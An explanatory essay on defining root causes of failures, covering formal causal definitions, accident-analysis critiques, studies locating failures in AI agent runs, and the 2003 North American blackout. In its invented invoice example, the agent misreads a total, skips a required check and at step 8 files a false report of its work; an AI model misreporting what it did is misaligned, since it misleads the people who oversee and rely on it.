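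*Why–because analysis*, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, follows multiple branches of causes. The analyst starts from the accident, lists the factors immediately behind it, and applies the but-for test to each. The analyst then checks whether those factors together would have been enough to cause the accident. If not, the list is incomplete. Repeating both tests for every factor produces a graph of the whole accident. This makes the tracing far more careful, but the analyst still has to decide where to stop, so the factors at the edge of the graph are the ones whose causes nobody pursued.

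Official definitions include a rule for where to stop tracing causes. A 1992 guideline from the US Department of Energy defines the root cause as the most fundamental cause that people can identify and correct, and whose correction would prevent this and similar occurrences. Read strictly, this rules out every step of a finished run. Nobody can correct a misreading that happened last week, and even if the agent had read the net total that day, it would still misread one total in five afterwards. The root cause has to be something that lasts, such as the agent's tendency to misread totals or a tool that accepts unchecked invoices. NASA's looser definition covers any factor behind an accident whose removal or change would have prevented the outcome, and typically there are several. Step 4 would count as a root cause under NASA's definition but not under the Energy Department's.

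### The start of the chain, or a change from outside

A formal definition can't rely on the investigator's sense of what is familiar. Solé and colleagues adopt one in which a root cause is an event that no other event causes. They count only exceptional conditions as events, so a step an agent takes can qualify if nothing exceptional led to it. Without that restriction, the definition would seem to exclude nearly every step. The misreading at step 4 qualifies because there was nothing wrong with the request or the file. The skipped check at step 5 also qualifies, unless the misreading led to it.

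Software that applies this idea often uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and looks for a variable with no incoming arrows. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability of Root Cause* that such a graph describes a population, while the failure to be explained is a single case. Diet may have no incoming arrows in a graph of the causes of high blood pressure, but a bad diet cannot explain the condition of a patient who eats well. Even a patient who eats badly may have high blood pressure for some other reason. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller adds a variable for the layout of the file, and the layout led the agent to misread the total, the misreading now has an incoming arrow and no longer qualifies as the root cause.

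Many engineering methods look instead for the component whose behaviour changed. In a structural causal model, each equation usually includes a noise term for everything the model leaves out. A component can therefore go wrong because its noise term takes an unusual value, as when something jolts a machine once, or because its equation changes, as when a worn part responds differently to the same load. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2024) defines a root cause as an outside change of either kind that raises the rate of failure.

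To find a root cause, Weilbach and colleagues fit a model to data from normal operation and work out which noise values must have produced the faulty run. They then replace one component's behaviour at one moment with its normal behaviour, keep everything else, and check whether the failure disappears. Some earlier methods replaced only the noise. Weilbach and colleagues identified more root causes by replacing the component's equation too.

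If a failure has only one root cause, the search can be very fast. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (2025) deals with cloud services and compares each component's readings before and during a failure. If a component's readings have not changed, the engineer can rule out everything upstream of it. If they have changed, the root cause must be that component or something upstream of it. When each component has few connections, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, so a thousand components might take a few dozen comparisons. This method does not work when there are several root causes, so the paper uses a different algorithm for those cases, which needs more tests.

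Weilbach's method also changes one thing at a time, on the grounds that several root causes are unlikely to occur at exactly the same moment. That assumption may be reasonable in a factory, but the method fails in cases of overdetermination such as the dry forest, where no single change prevents the fire.

In the invoice run, this kind of method would pick step 4. The agent normally reads the right total four times in five, so replacing its recorded reading at step 4 with its normal behaviour, while leaving its other choices as recorded, gives the run a 0.80 probability of success. The same replacement gives 0.60 at step 5, because the agent normally runs the ledger check three times in five, and only 0.15 at step 6, because an agent with an unchecked gross total rarely sends the right amount.

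These scores depend on how far each choice departed from the agent's habits, which is a questionable criterion for a root cause because it cannot detect a flaw that has always been present. If the agent had always skipped the ledger check, step 5 would score 0, even though skipping it would be the worst habit in the run.

### The chain of actions

In *Diagnosis as Computing Causal Chains from Event Traces*, Khan and Soutchanski (2018) identify which actions in a record are the root causes of a failure. They use the *situation calculus*, a logic in which every change in the world results from an action. First they find the action that made the failure permanently true. Then they work out which conditions had to hold beforehand for that action to be possible and to have its effect, and find the action that made those conditions true. They repeat this until every remaining condition already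 held at the start.

They prove that each record has exactly one such chain, and that the actions in the chain would produce the failure without the rest of the record. Finding the chain is a good way to remove irrelevant steps from a long log, but it does not identify a root cause. In one of their examples, three philosophers sit around a table with a fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. Each picks up the fork on his left, and then all three wait for a second fork. The chain consists of all three actions, and only their order distinguishes the first from the others. Khan and Soutchanski's 2020 paper on the hacked car has "root causes" in its title, but its definition also yields the whole chain.

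An analyst who wants a single action could choose the first or last link in the causal chain. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) calls the last link the *primary cause*. In the invoice run, that is step 6, which is again too close to the failure to explain much.

The first link in the causal chain can be a worse choice of root cause. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a nuclear plant's cooling system fails, is repaired, and fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the plant having no cooling. But in their model only a working cooling system can fail, so the repair is also a cause. The repair was possible only because of the first failure, so the chain begins with that failure, even though it had already been fixed.

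This result depends on how the modeller describes the actions. In the hacked car, the key-fob attack is possible whether or not hackers already control the car, so the first attack and the recovery from it are not part of the causal chain. If the key-fob attack were possible only when hackers did not already control the car, both would be causes.

Omissions are another difficulty, because only actions can be causes in this logic. In a natural model of the invoice run, the chain would go from opening the file at step 3, through reading the gross total at step 4, to sending the invoice at step 6. It would begin with a step the agent did right and leave out the check it skipped.

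### An individual cause and a root condition

Lu and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from using methods designed to find causes when nobody has defined a root cause. Their definition has two conditions, both about a single case. Let V be the suspected root cause, which may combine several variables, and W the outcome.

- *Individual cause.* There are two values of V, v and v′, that lead to different outcomes in this case. In symbols, W(v) ≠ W(v′).
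- *Root condition.* No other variable U affects W by way of V. Let V(u) be the value that V takes when U is set to u. Then W(V(u)) = W(V(u′)) for any two values of U.

The first condition is like the but-for test, except that V's actual value does not matter. The second tests for a cause further upstream. If changing U changes V, and that change in V changes the outcome, then V only passes on an influence that began elsewhere.

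The main example is a patient with a bad diet, heart disease and high blood pressure. In the population, diet affects heart disease and heart disease affects blood pressure. In this patient, each link may be present or missing, so there are four possibilities.

| Did diet affect this patient's heart disease? | Did heart disease affect this patient's blood pressure? | Root cause of the high blood pressure |
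|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | No | Neither |
| No | Yes | Heart disease |
| Yes | Yes | Diet |

All four patients look the same to a doctor who knows only that they have all three conditions.

It might seem simpler to find the nearest cause, then the cause of that, and so on until the trail ends, as the five whys does. This is unsafe because causation is not always *transitive*: a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the result. Lu and colleagues show this with two equations:

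- X₂ = 1 − X₁
- Y = max(X₁, X₂)

Changing X₁ changes X₂, and changing X₂ can change Y. But Y is 1 whatever X₁ is, because whenever X₁ is 0, X₂ is 1.

An invented case fits these equations. An agent gets prices from its main tool when the tool is running (X₁ = 1) and from a fallback script when the tool is down (X₂ = 1). Both use the same outdated price list, so the price is wrong either way (Y = 1). One day the tool is down, and the agent quotes a wrong price. The price was wrong because the fallback ran; with the tool down and the fallback switched off, the agent would have had no price to quote. The fallback ran because the main tool was down. Both explanations are correct, and each passes the but-for test. Yet making the main tool more reliable won't correct the price, because the main tool uses the same outdated list.

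The definition avoids this mistake. The state of the main tool (X₁) is not a root cause because it does not cause the wrong price. The fallback (X₂) is a cause, but it fails the root condition because the main tool acts through it. Only the two together are a root cause, since switching both off would prevent the wrong price and nothing else in the model acts on them. The engineer might well guess that the two share a fault, but the definition cannot identify the price list unless the model includes it.

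Nobody can observe what would have happened under every alternative, so Lu and colleagues also define the *probability of root cause*, the chance that both conditions hold given the evidence. To calculate it from data, they assume monotonicity, no confounding, and hidden influences that are independent across variables.

In the invoice run, the probability of root cause and the probability of necessity rank the steps differently. The model here has only three variables: the misreading at step 4, the wrong invoice at step 6, and the failure. Of every 40 runs that fail after a misreading, 25 would have succeeded without it, so the misreading is their root cause. In the other 15 it made no difference, so the root cause is at step 6. For a failed run with both errors, the probability of root cause is therefore 25/40 for step 4 and 15/40 for step 6. The probability of necessity is also 25/40 for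 step 4, but it is 1 for step 6, so an analyst who ranked the steps by it would choose step 6.

Lu and colleagues prove that when every path from an earlier event to the outcome goes through a later one, measures of this older kind can never rank the earlier event higher. In a larger version of the blood-pressure example, the patient also doesn't exercise. The older measure gives heart disease 0.72, lack of exercise 0.34 and diet 0.19. The probability of root cause reduces heart disease to 0.24 and leaves the other two unchanged. It gives diet and lack of exercise a combined 0.54, which leaves a 0.22 chance that none of the listed factors is the root cause.

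Of the formal definitions, this one comes closest to what people seem to mean by a root cause, but it often identifies more than one. If a misread total and a skipped check are both needed for the failure, and neither affects the other, then each is a root cause, and so are the two together. The definition also does not distinguish faults from ordinary conditions. If the model included the client's order, the order would be a root cause of the wrong invoice. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this by choosing variables that represent illnesses, broken parts and the like, but that choice already depends on judging what is abnormal. They also acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that data alone generally cannot confirm them.

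The definition also doesn't match the reason they give for wanting it. They say treating the heart disease may bring only temporary relief if the patient keeps eating badly. But the definition concerns what would have happened if the patient had eaten differently in the past, and a better diet now may not heal a damaged heart.

### The case against a single root cause

Many people who study accidents think it is a mistake to look for a root cause. Dekker (2017) says in the opening chapters of *The Field Guide* that there is no such thing as a root or primary cause. The physician Richard Cook had already made the argument in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Hospitals and power stations have so many safeguards that one fault rarely leads to disaster. An accident requires several faults at once, each insufficient alone, so no single one can be the root. Cook thought people name one anyway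 because they need something specific to blame.

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, brought this view to software. In *The Infinite Hows* (2014), he objects that the five whys reduces branching causes to a single chain, which tends to end with a person as the cause. He prefers to ask how the failure happened, because the answers describe the conditions people were working in.

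The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the choice of a cause may reveal more about the analyst than about the accident. She discusses the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the navigation computer. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. An analyst could attribute the crash to the pilots, the airline's training, the design of the computer, or the mismatch between the computer and the printed charts, and each explanation would fit the events. Leveson also holds that interactions between parts can cause an accident even when no part has failed, in which case a search for the faulty event will find nothing.

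The usual defence of looking for a single root cause is that engineers have to start repairs somewhere. If forty conditions contributed to an outage, an engineer cannot change them all. That is a fair reason to look for one thing to fix, but it gives up most of the claim that one condition was the root cause. The best thing to fix may not be what caused the failure. Seat belts, for example, save many lives, although a missing seat belt hardly ever causes a crash. An engineer who calls the best place for a repair "the root cause" is deciding what to change in the future, and should expect another engineer with a different budget to choose differently.

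Cook's argument is about well-defended systems, but many agents have few defences. If an agent misreads a total and copies it into an invoice without any check, that one error is enough to cause the failure, and it would be pedantic to deny that it was the root cause. Cook's objection is strongest for runs in which the failure builds up gradually, like many of those that Rahman and colleagues studied.

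### How far to go in the invoice run

An analyst of the invoice run can reasonably stop at step 4, where the agent misread the total. The misreading introduced the wrong amount, and nothing exceptional led to it. People who work with agents have seen similar errors, so by Rasmussen's account it is a familiar explanation. But step 4 is a poor place for a repair if nobody knows how to make the agent read every total correctly.

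Someone who wants to fix the system will also ask how a misread total could reach the client. Suppose also that the invoicing tool accepts invoices without a record of the ledger check. A simple block would have refused the invoice at step 6 until the agent had run the check. The lack of this block passes the but-for test and, unlike step 4, meets the Energy Department's definition. It would also satisfy both of Lu's conditions in a model that included it.

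But the missing block is not a step. It was missing from before step 1 until after step 8, and the record of the run does not mention it. It also did not cause the misreading, so an analyst who traced the wrong amount back from step 6 to step 4 and beyond would not find it. To find it, the analyst has to ask at each step what should have stopped the error, as well as what produced it.

The invented figures allow a rough comparison of the two repairs. An agent that never misread the total would succeed in 85% of runs, up from 80%. With the block, the agent would still misread one total in five, but it would always run the check afterwards, so its success rate after a misreading would rise from 60% to 90%. If the check does no harm after a correct reading, at least 86% of runs would then succeed (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.86). The gains are almost the same, but the block is one rule in one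 tool, which a developer could probably add the same afternoon.

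## Can an event be sufficient for failure while recovery is still possible?

An analyst who has to name a step, rather than a missing block in a tool, needs a criterion that excludes errors the agent repaired and anything it did after the run was lost. One criterion in use picks the earliest causally sufficient event at which recovery was still possible. On a strict reading, no event can meet this criterion, because recovery is impossible after an event that guarantees failure. That excludes even steps 4, 5 and 6 of the invoice run. The criterion seems to point to one of those three, since the mistyped file name at step 2 did no harm and the run was already lost by step 8.

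### What each word requires

The word *event* has to cover omissions, or the skipped ledger check at step 5 could not qualify. It may also have to cover things that happen to the agent, since Zhao and colleagues traced 8.8% of the failures they studied to an obstacle in the environment. *Earliest* is useful only after the other words have been used to narrow the candidates, because applying it alone would lead us to choose step 2.

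If an event only had to be *sufficient* for failure, the false report at step 8 would qualify. Failure is certain after that report, but only because the client already has the wrong invoice. The word *causally* adds the requirement that the event contribute to the failure.

*Recovery* could mean that the agent repairs the error or that the run succeeds. Rahman and colleagues use the second meaning, on the grounds that a return to correct steps does not by itself make a run succeed. An agent can repair an error and still fail because of it. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a repaired error on its list of possible causes if the repair came after more than half of the run had gone by, when the agent may have too few steps left to finish.

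The vaguest part is the phrase *at which recovery was still possible*. It doesn't specify whether recovery must be possible just before or just after the event, who would carry it out, or how many steps would be left.

### Three ways out of the contradiction

Suppose an analyst lists every way a run might continue from a given point. An event is sufficient for failure if every continuation on the list ends in failure, and recovery is possible if at least one ends in success. When the analyst judges both conditions from the same moment and with the same list, the two conditions contradict each other, so no event can meet a criterion that requires both. In the invoice run, which uses invented figures, the chance of success after the event would have to be both zero and above zero.

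Both conditions can hold if they apply at different moments, with recovery possible just before the event and failure certain just after it. Under this reading, the event is step 6, where the chance of success falls from 0.15 to 0. This is the simplest reading because it needs only one assumption about the continuation, but it makes the word "earliest" redundant, since the chance can fall to 0 only once in a run. The chance before a step is an average over the actions the agent might take, so once it reaches 0, every possible next action leaves it there.

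On this reading, the root cause also tends to be a step that explains very little. An agent that repairs software usually ends by submitting its changes, and until then it could in principle still correct them, so the root cause of most of its failures would be that it submitted. This answer is more useful for deciding where to put a safeguard, and the block on unchecked invoices would have acted at step 6.

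An analyst can also resolve the conflict by assessing both conditions at the same moment, judging sufficiency by what the agent did next and recovery by what it could have done. After the misreading at step 4, the agent skipped the check and sent the figure it had. Given those choices, the wrong total was enough to cause failure, but the agent would have recovered if it had run the check. Under this approach, step 4 is therefore the root cause.

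The word "causally" is needed because, if the analyst holds all the later steps as recorded, failure follows every step in the run, including the correct ones at steps 1 and 3. Step 4 stands out because it is the earliest step where a correction, in this case a correct reading, would have changed the outcome without intervening on the agent's later choices.

This interpretation makes the label depend on luck. By the invented figures, about 60 of every 100 runs with the misreading still succeed. The agent does the same thing at step 4 in all 100 runs, but the misreading counts as a harmless slip in those 60 and as the root cause in many of the other 40. That is acceptable when explaining one past failure, but a developer who collected only root causes would miss more than half of the misreadings.

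The remaining option is to weaken sufficiency, so that the event only has to make failure more likely than not. The chance of failure is 0.40 after step 4 and 0.85 after step 5, so step 5 counts as the root cause even though there is still a 0.15 chance of recovery. Courts use a similar standard of proof, but nothing about agents makes one half the right threshold. With a threshold of one third, the root cause would be step 4, and with nine tenths it would be step 6.

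A fixed threshold also works badly for weak agents. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success after successive steps by restarting the same agent many times from each of those points. The weaker of their two agents solved 34% of its tasks, so on a typical task it was more likely to fail than succeed before it had done anything. Instead of using a threshold, they look for the largest drop in the chance of success. In the invoice run, the chance drops by 0.20 at step 4, 0.45 at step 5 and 0.15 at step 6, so the method again selects step 5.

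Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* if none does. The invoice run narrowly qualifies as a cliff, since step 5 accounts for 56% of the loss. Most of the real failures were erosions, including 30 of the stronger agent's 47 failed runs. In an erosion, the step that takes failure past any given threshold may be no worse than its neighbours. Shen and colleagues' procedure needs almost 300 restarts per run, and in their simulations it found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time.

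### How published definitions put it

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of 170 failed runs, defines the critical failure step in two ways. It uses "failure" for any error along the way. The introduction defines the critical failure step as the first unrecoverable failure by any agent. The instructions for annotators define it as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. In the invoice run, the first definition gives step 6 and the second gives step 4.

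Barke and colleagues illustrate the definition with a run from Who&When, in which a team of agents had to extract information from documents on the web. The browsing agent could not reliably open the documents, and Who&When labels this access problem, at step 3, as the error responsible for the failure. But the coordinating agent worked around this problem by handing the work to an agent that specialises in files. The file agent downloaded a PDF to one location, then at step 33 tried to open a file at another location, where none existed. Barke and colleagues therefore label step 33 as the root cause instead.

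The example is a good argument against blaming the first error, since the team had overcome the access problem long before the run failed. It is weaker evidence that step 33 was unrecoverable. Barke and colleagues write that the wrong path made recovery impossible, but the record shows only that the agents did not recover. The PDF was presumably still on the disk, and listing the folder's contents might well have found it.

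Other collections of failed runs use similar wording. Zhang and colleagues cover long runs from several fields. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng et al., 2026) covers agents that control a robot arm in a simulated laboratory, and *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) covers agents that search the web. The table applies each definition literally to the invoice run.

| Source | The root cause is the earliest… | Step |
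|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues, introduction | error that is unrecoverable | 6 |
| Barke and colleagues, instructions | error in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | step introducing a decisive error that is still unrepaired at the end | 4 |
| Gao and colleagues | uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed | 6 |
| Liang and colleagues | decision that establishes the mechanism of the failure | 4 |
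| Qi and colleagues | error whose correction, with correct behaviour from then on, would bring success | 2 |

Gao and colleagues probably do not apply their definition as strictly as they word it. Their agents can submit only one result per run, and errors of observation, such as misread digits, account for 8% to 23% of each agent's failures. An agent that misreads a dial can often read it again before submitting, so on a strict reading of the definition the run could still succeed. Blaming the misreading makes sense only if the test is whether the agent actually corrected it, rather than whether it could have.

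When a run has two causes, they take the earlier one that alone suffices for failure. Two such causes could occur in their laboratory, where an agent has to report an accurate result and also return the equipment to its place. A bad reading or a misplaced part can ruin a run on its own, so if both occur, the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Taking the earlier one is a sensible way to break the tie, but it doesn't help with the invoice run, where the misreading and the skipped check led to failure only in combination.

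Under the definition from Liang and colleagues, correcting the critical step must put the right answer within reach of "competent subsequent search", but they assume a competent continuation only after the correction. If they also assumed one after the error, the agent would often catch the error, and the step would no longer be critical. In the invoice run, a competent agent would run the ledger check whichever total it had read. Correcting step 4 raises the same agent's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.85, and any further gain comes from replacing the agent with a better one. The definition is still workable because the failure has to arise from the step itself, which rules out the mistyped file name. Liang and colleagues also accept that the exact step can be ambiguous, so their annotators mark a short span of acceptable answers around it.

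The definition that Qi and colleagues adapted from Who&When does not rule out the mistyped file name as the critical error. If the agent had typed the right name and done everything else correctly, the client would have received the right amount. Taken literally, the definition would make the first error the critical one in almost any run that could have succeeded. Qi and colleagues clearly do not intend this. Their annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs and judged 331 of them not critical. The agents had later repaired 61.9% of those 331.

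### Did the agent not recover, or could it not?

An analyst can tell from a record that an agent did not recover, but needs further evidence, such as an irreversible action or repeated attempts from the same point, to establish that it could not. Most published definitions rely on the record alone, as does the most detailed study of when recovery ends.

Zhao and colleagues ran seven language models from 2025 in three agent programs on 89 command-line tasks, scored only by the final state of the machine. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs and decided the final labels.

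In runs with a median length of 27 steps, the median positions were step 7 for the decisive error (the one that determined the failure), step 12 for lock-in (after which no recovery was seen) and step 16 for the first visible sign. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, even though their median positions are five steps apart, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. In 239 runs, recovery remained possible for more than ten steps after the decisive error. In 39.1% of runs, the decisive error was also the point of lock-in, so an analyst who requires recovery to remain possible after the decisive error will find no such error in those runs.

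In the git run, lock-in came at step 6, four steps after the silent command at step 2. In the steps that followed, the agent wrote the pages of a website in the wrong directory. It could have copied them into the repository at any time, so Zhao's group can't be literally right to call this work irreversible. The error message at step 23 made the problem plain, and even then a competent programmer with a few steps left could probably have fixed it. If the agent had fixed it, the annotators would not have put lock-in at step 6, although step 6 itself would have been the same.

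Zhao and colleagues define an unrecoverable error as one from which they observed no recovery. They do not claim to know that recovery was impossible.

In another of their cases, recovery seems to have been possible throughout. An agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but the machine reported that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder elsewhere. But its second attempt had chained two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The error message came from the second command, so the first, which created the folder without `sudo`, had almost certainly worked. The agent could have recovered just by checking whether the folder existed.

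Other figures from the study also suggest that many agents could have recovered but didn't. Signs of error appeared about as often in failed runs as in successful ones (72% and 74%). While recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. This difference doesn't prove that the failed agents could have recovered, because the successful runs may have involved easier tasks or clearer signs.

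In 82% of failed runs the agent continued after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues count those steps as wasted. They suggest that detecting when recovery is impossible would avoid many of these steps. This would work if recovery really were impossible, but lock-in can be identified only in hindsight, and a system that stopped agents whenever it suspected lock-in would also stop some that were about to recover. In the study's successful runs, recovery from an error took a median of five steps.

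Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a monitor, judged whether unfinished runs had already locked in, based on 2,659 partial records from 600 runs, half of which failed. It caught 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. Of the monitor's alarms, 82% were correct, but its median warning time before lock-in was zero.

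### Who could have recovered?

Whether recovery is possible depends on who attempts it. Shen and colleagues test whether the same agent can recover by restarting it from different steps. In one run, the agent was trying to fix a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. When it was restarted from before step 6, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6 it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 restarts from after that step succeeded. The search did no damage, so any programmer or a better agent could have looked somewhere else next, but this agent almost never would.

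They also identify a *point of no return*, after which they are 95% confident that the agent's chance of success is below 15%. In practice this takes 24 restarts with no successes, which is much better evidence than a record in which nobody saw a recovery, though it doesn't rule out a small chance of one. All 47 of the stronger agent's failed runs had such a point, typically six steps after the largest drop. In the invoice run, the agent has a 0.15 chance after step 5, and 24 restarts from there would all fail only about one time in fifty, so the method would nearly always put the point of no return at step 6.

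Even for a single agent, whether recovery is still possible depends on how many steps the agent has left. Each restart had only the steps remaining from the original allowance of 100, and 31% of the restarts used them all. When Shen's group repeated part of the measurement on ten runs with a full allowance, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and came later in the other four. In some cases, then, recovery had looked impossible only because the agent had too few steps left.

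The standard of an ideal agent avoids these complications, but it is too generous. An ideal agent can undo anything reversible, so recovery stays possible until an irreversible action or the end of the run. In the invoice run this standard gives the same answer, since nobody can recall the invoice after step 6. In the git run, it would put the end of recovery somewhere after step 23, perhaps at the last step. Its one advantage is that it still gives an answer when the task was beyond the agent from the start. On 28 of the 150 tasks that Shen's group tried, their stronger agent failed all eight attempts. That agent may never have had a chance of succeeding on those tasks, in which case there is no step at which it lost that chance.

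A human can recover from errors that the agent could not recover from, but needs a reason to check for them. A clerk could have compared the invoice with the ledger at any time before step 6, but the first sign of the fatal error came at step 7. Recovery also depends on the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents that operated computers noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck without that kind of feedback.

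Adding a human reviewer can also change which step counts as sufficient. Suppose a clerk reviews every invoice before it goes out and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. The chance of failure after the skipped check falls from 0.85 to 0.085, so step 5 no longer makes failure more likely than not, even though the agent behaves the same way.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, but counts an error as recoverable while a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, the paper blames the verifier's step. The same principle would select step 5 in the invoice run, because the ledger check was required and would have exposed the wrong total. "Inevitable" is too strong a word in that case, because the agent still had a 0.15 chance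 of recovering after skipping the check.

Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, and exclude later steps that merely pass an error on. In one of their runs, a travel-planning agent mistook nightly room prices for the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the room cost unchanged. The annotators marked step 73, where the agent first recorded the wrong price. If a later agent had been explicitly assigned to check that price, Chen and colleagues would mark the failed check instead. Chen and colleagues' rule suits an analyst who is assigning responsibility, but it depends more on the written division of labour than on what the checker can do. A verifier that misses nine errors in ten gives the team little chance of recovery, yet an analyst following the rule would still blame it for each error it missed.

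## How did investigators decide when the 2003 blackout could no longer be stopped?

The record of an agent's run seldom shows whether the agent could still have recovered, but engineers investigating a power failure can calculate what the grid would have done if something had gone differently. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) and NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) both reconstruct the day's events. NERC was the industry body that wrote reliability standards for the grid but could not enforce them.

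### From one generator to fifty million people

The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy supplied Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's control room ran the local grid. A regional coordinator called MISO monitored the grid and was responsible for warning of trouble. A line or generator *trips* when it disconnects automatically. The last column of the table gives the power on each line as a share of its emergency rating, the most power it may carry for a short time.

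| Time | Event | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's monitoring software gives a bad result because it lacks the status of a line that has tripped | – |
| 13:31 | The generator Eastlake 5 trips | – |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | – |
| 15:05:41 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips | 88% |
| 15:39–16:09 | Sixteen smaller lines trip, one after another | – |
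| 15:41:35 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips for good | 93% |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips | 130% |
| 16:10:45 | The north-east separates from the rest of the eastern grid | – |

The Eastlake 5 generator tripped while its operator was trying to help raise low voltages. Raising voltage takes reactive power, a component of alternating-current power that does not travel far. The control room asked for more of it, and the operator promised to push the unit to its "max max". The generator's voltage-control equipment then failed, and Cleveland lost the reactive power it had been getting from the unit, as well as 612 megawatts (MW) of ordinary power.

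The alarm software stalled while processing an event, and nobody in the control room noticed. Computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 15:19 about a line that had tripped briefly, a FirstEnergy operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. No operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong until 15:42.

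By then, three of the main lines into the area had hit trees. As each one tripped, its power moved to the remaining lines, including a network of smaller ones that could not carry it. Sammis–Star was the last major path into the area. Less than five minutes after it tripped, the failure had spread through Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York.

### Simulating a different afternoon

To find out what might have prevented this, the investigators used *power-flow simulation*. Electricity divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the current. A computer can therefore calculate the flow on every line and the voltage at every junction from the generators, demand and connections at a given moment. An investigator can then remove a line, restore a generator or reduce demand, and solve the equations again. This is the same operation as an intervention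 in a structural causal model, except that the equations come from the laws of physics.

| Change to the grid | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Any one of more than 800 possible losses, just before 15:05:41 | All lines and voltages stay within limits |
| A further loss after Harding–Chamberlin trips | Two of the losses tested push lines above their emergency ratings |
| The same, but with Eastlake 5 running | No line exceeds its emergency rating |
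| No power passing through the area for other utilities, at 15:42 | The load on Sammis–Star falls by only 4% |
| Either Harding–Chamberlin or Hanna–Juniper back in service | Some of the smaller lines remain overloaded |
| Both of them back in service | All the smaller lines return to within their emergency ratings |

The Task Force puts so much weight on 15:05 because until then the grid was secure by the industry's standard, meaning it could lose any one element and stay within its limits. The margin was small, however. If the Perry nuclear plant had tripped just before 15:05, another 150 MW of demand, about 2% of the local total, could have caused a voltage collapse.

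A blackout was still avoidable after the loss of that security at 15:05:41. No line was overloaded yet, and NERC's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore security. But the operators did not know that they had lost a line, and the next one tripped 26 minutes later.

Both investigations concluded that by about 15:46 the only practical remedy was to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers. The Task Force estimates that FirstEnergy would have had to shed at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, and NERC gives a range of 1,500 to 2,500 MW. That was 22% to 37% of the area's demand at 15:05, which was 6,715 MW. The Task Force adds that even load shedding may have been too late by 15:46. The amount required was growing quickly as more lines tripped, and FirstEnergy had given its operators no means of shedding so much load within minutes.

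Both investigations nevertheless date the start of the uncontrollable cascade to 16:05:57, when the Sammis–Star line tripped. This closed the main route for power from eastern to northern Ohio while demand there was still high, which instantly overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. The last practical chance to act had come about twenty minutes earlier. A large enough cut in demand might still have worked for part of that time, but nobody had a switch that could make it. When the blackout became unstoppable therefore depended on FirstEnergy's equipment and procedures as well as on the physics.

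Calling the blackout "uncontrollable" also assumes the rest of the grid as it existed at the time. During the cascade, some protective devices may have responded to very large power flows as if they were short circuits and shut down lines that had no fault. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* raises the possibility that equipment built to tolerate more disruption would have diluted the disturbance.

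### Events and standing conditions

The Task Force names four groups of causes:

1. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand the weaknesses of FirstEnergy's grid, especially the risk of voltage collapse.
2. FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating.
3. FirstEnergy did not control the trees under its lines.
4. The organisations overseeing the grid did not provide effective diagnostic support.

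The listed causes are mostly standing conditions. Even the second group consists of missing procedures and backup tools, although it sounds like something that happened that afternoon. The list doesn't name any of the afternoon's events (the generator trip, the stalled software and the line trips) as a cause in its own right. Yet in its account of the afternoon, the Task Force calls the computer failures and the loss of lines to trees the most important causes.

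The difference comes from how the Task Force uses the word "cause". It ties causes to the organisations that had a duty to anticipate trouble, so it identifies the cause as the failure to manage reactive power and says that a shortage of reactive power was "not a cause in itself". Reporters did not always keep to this distinction, and the Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) listed the shortage itself among the causes.

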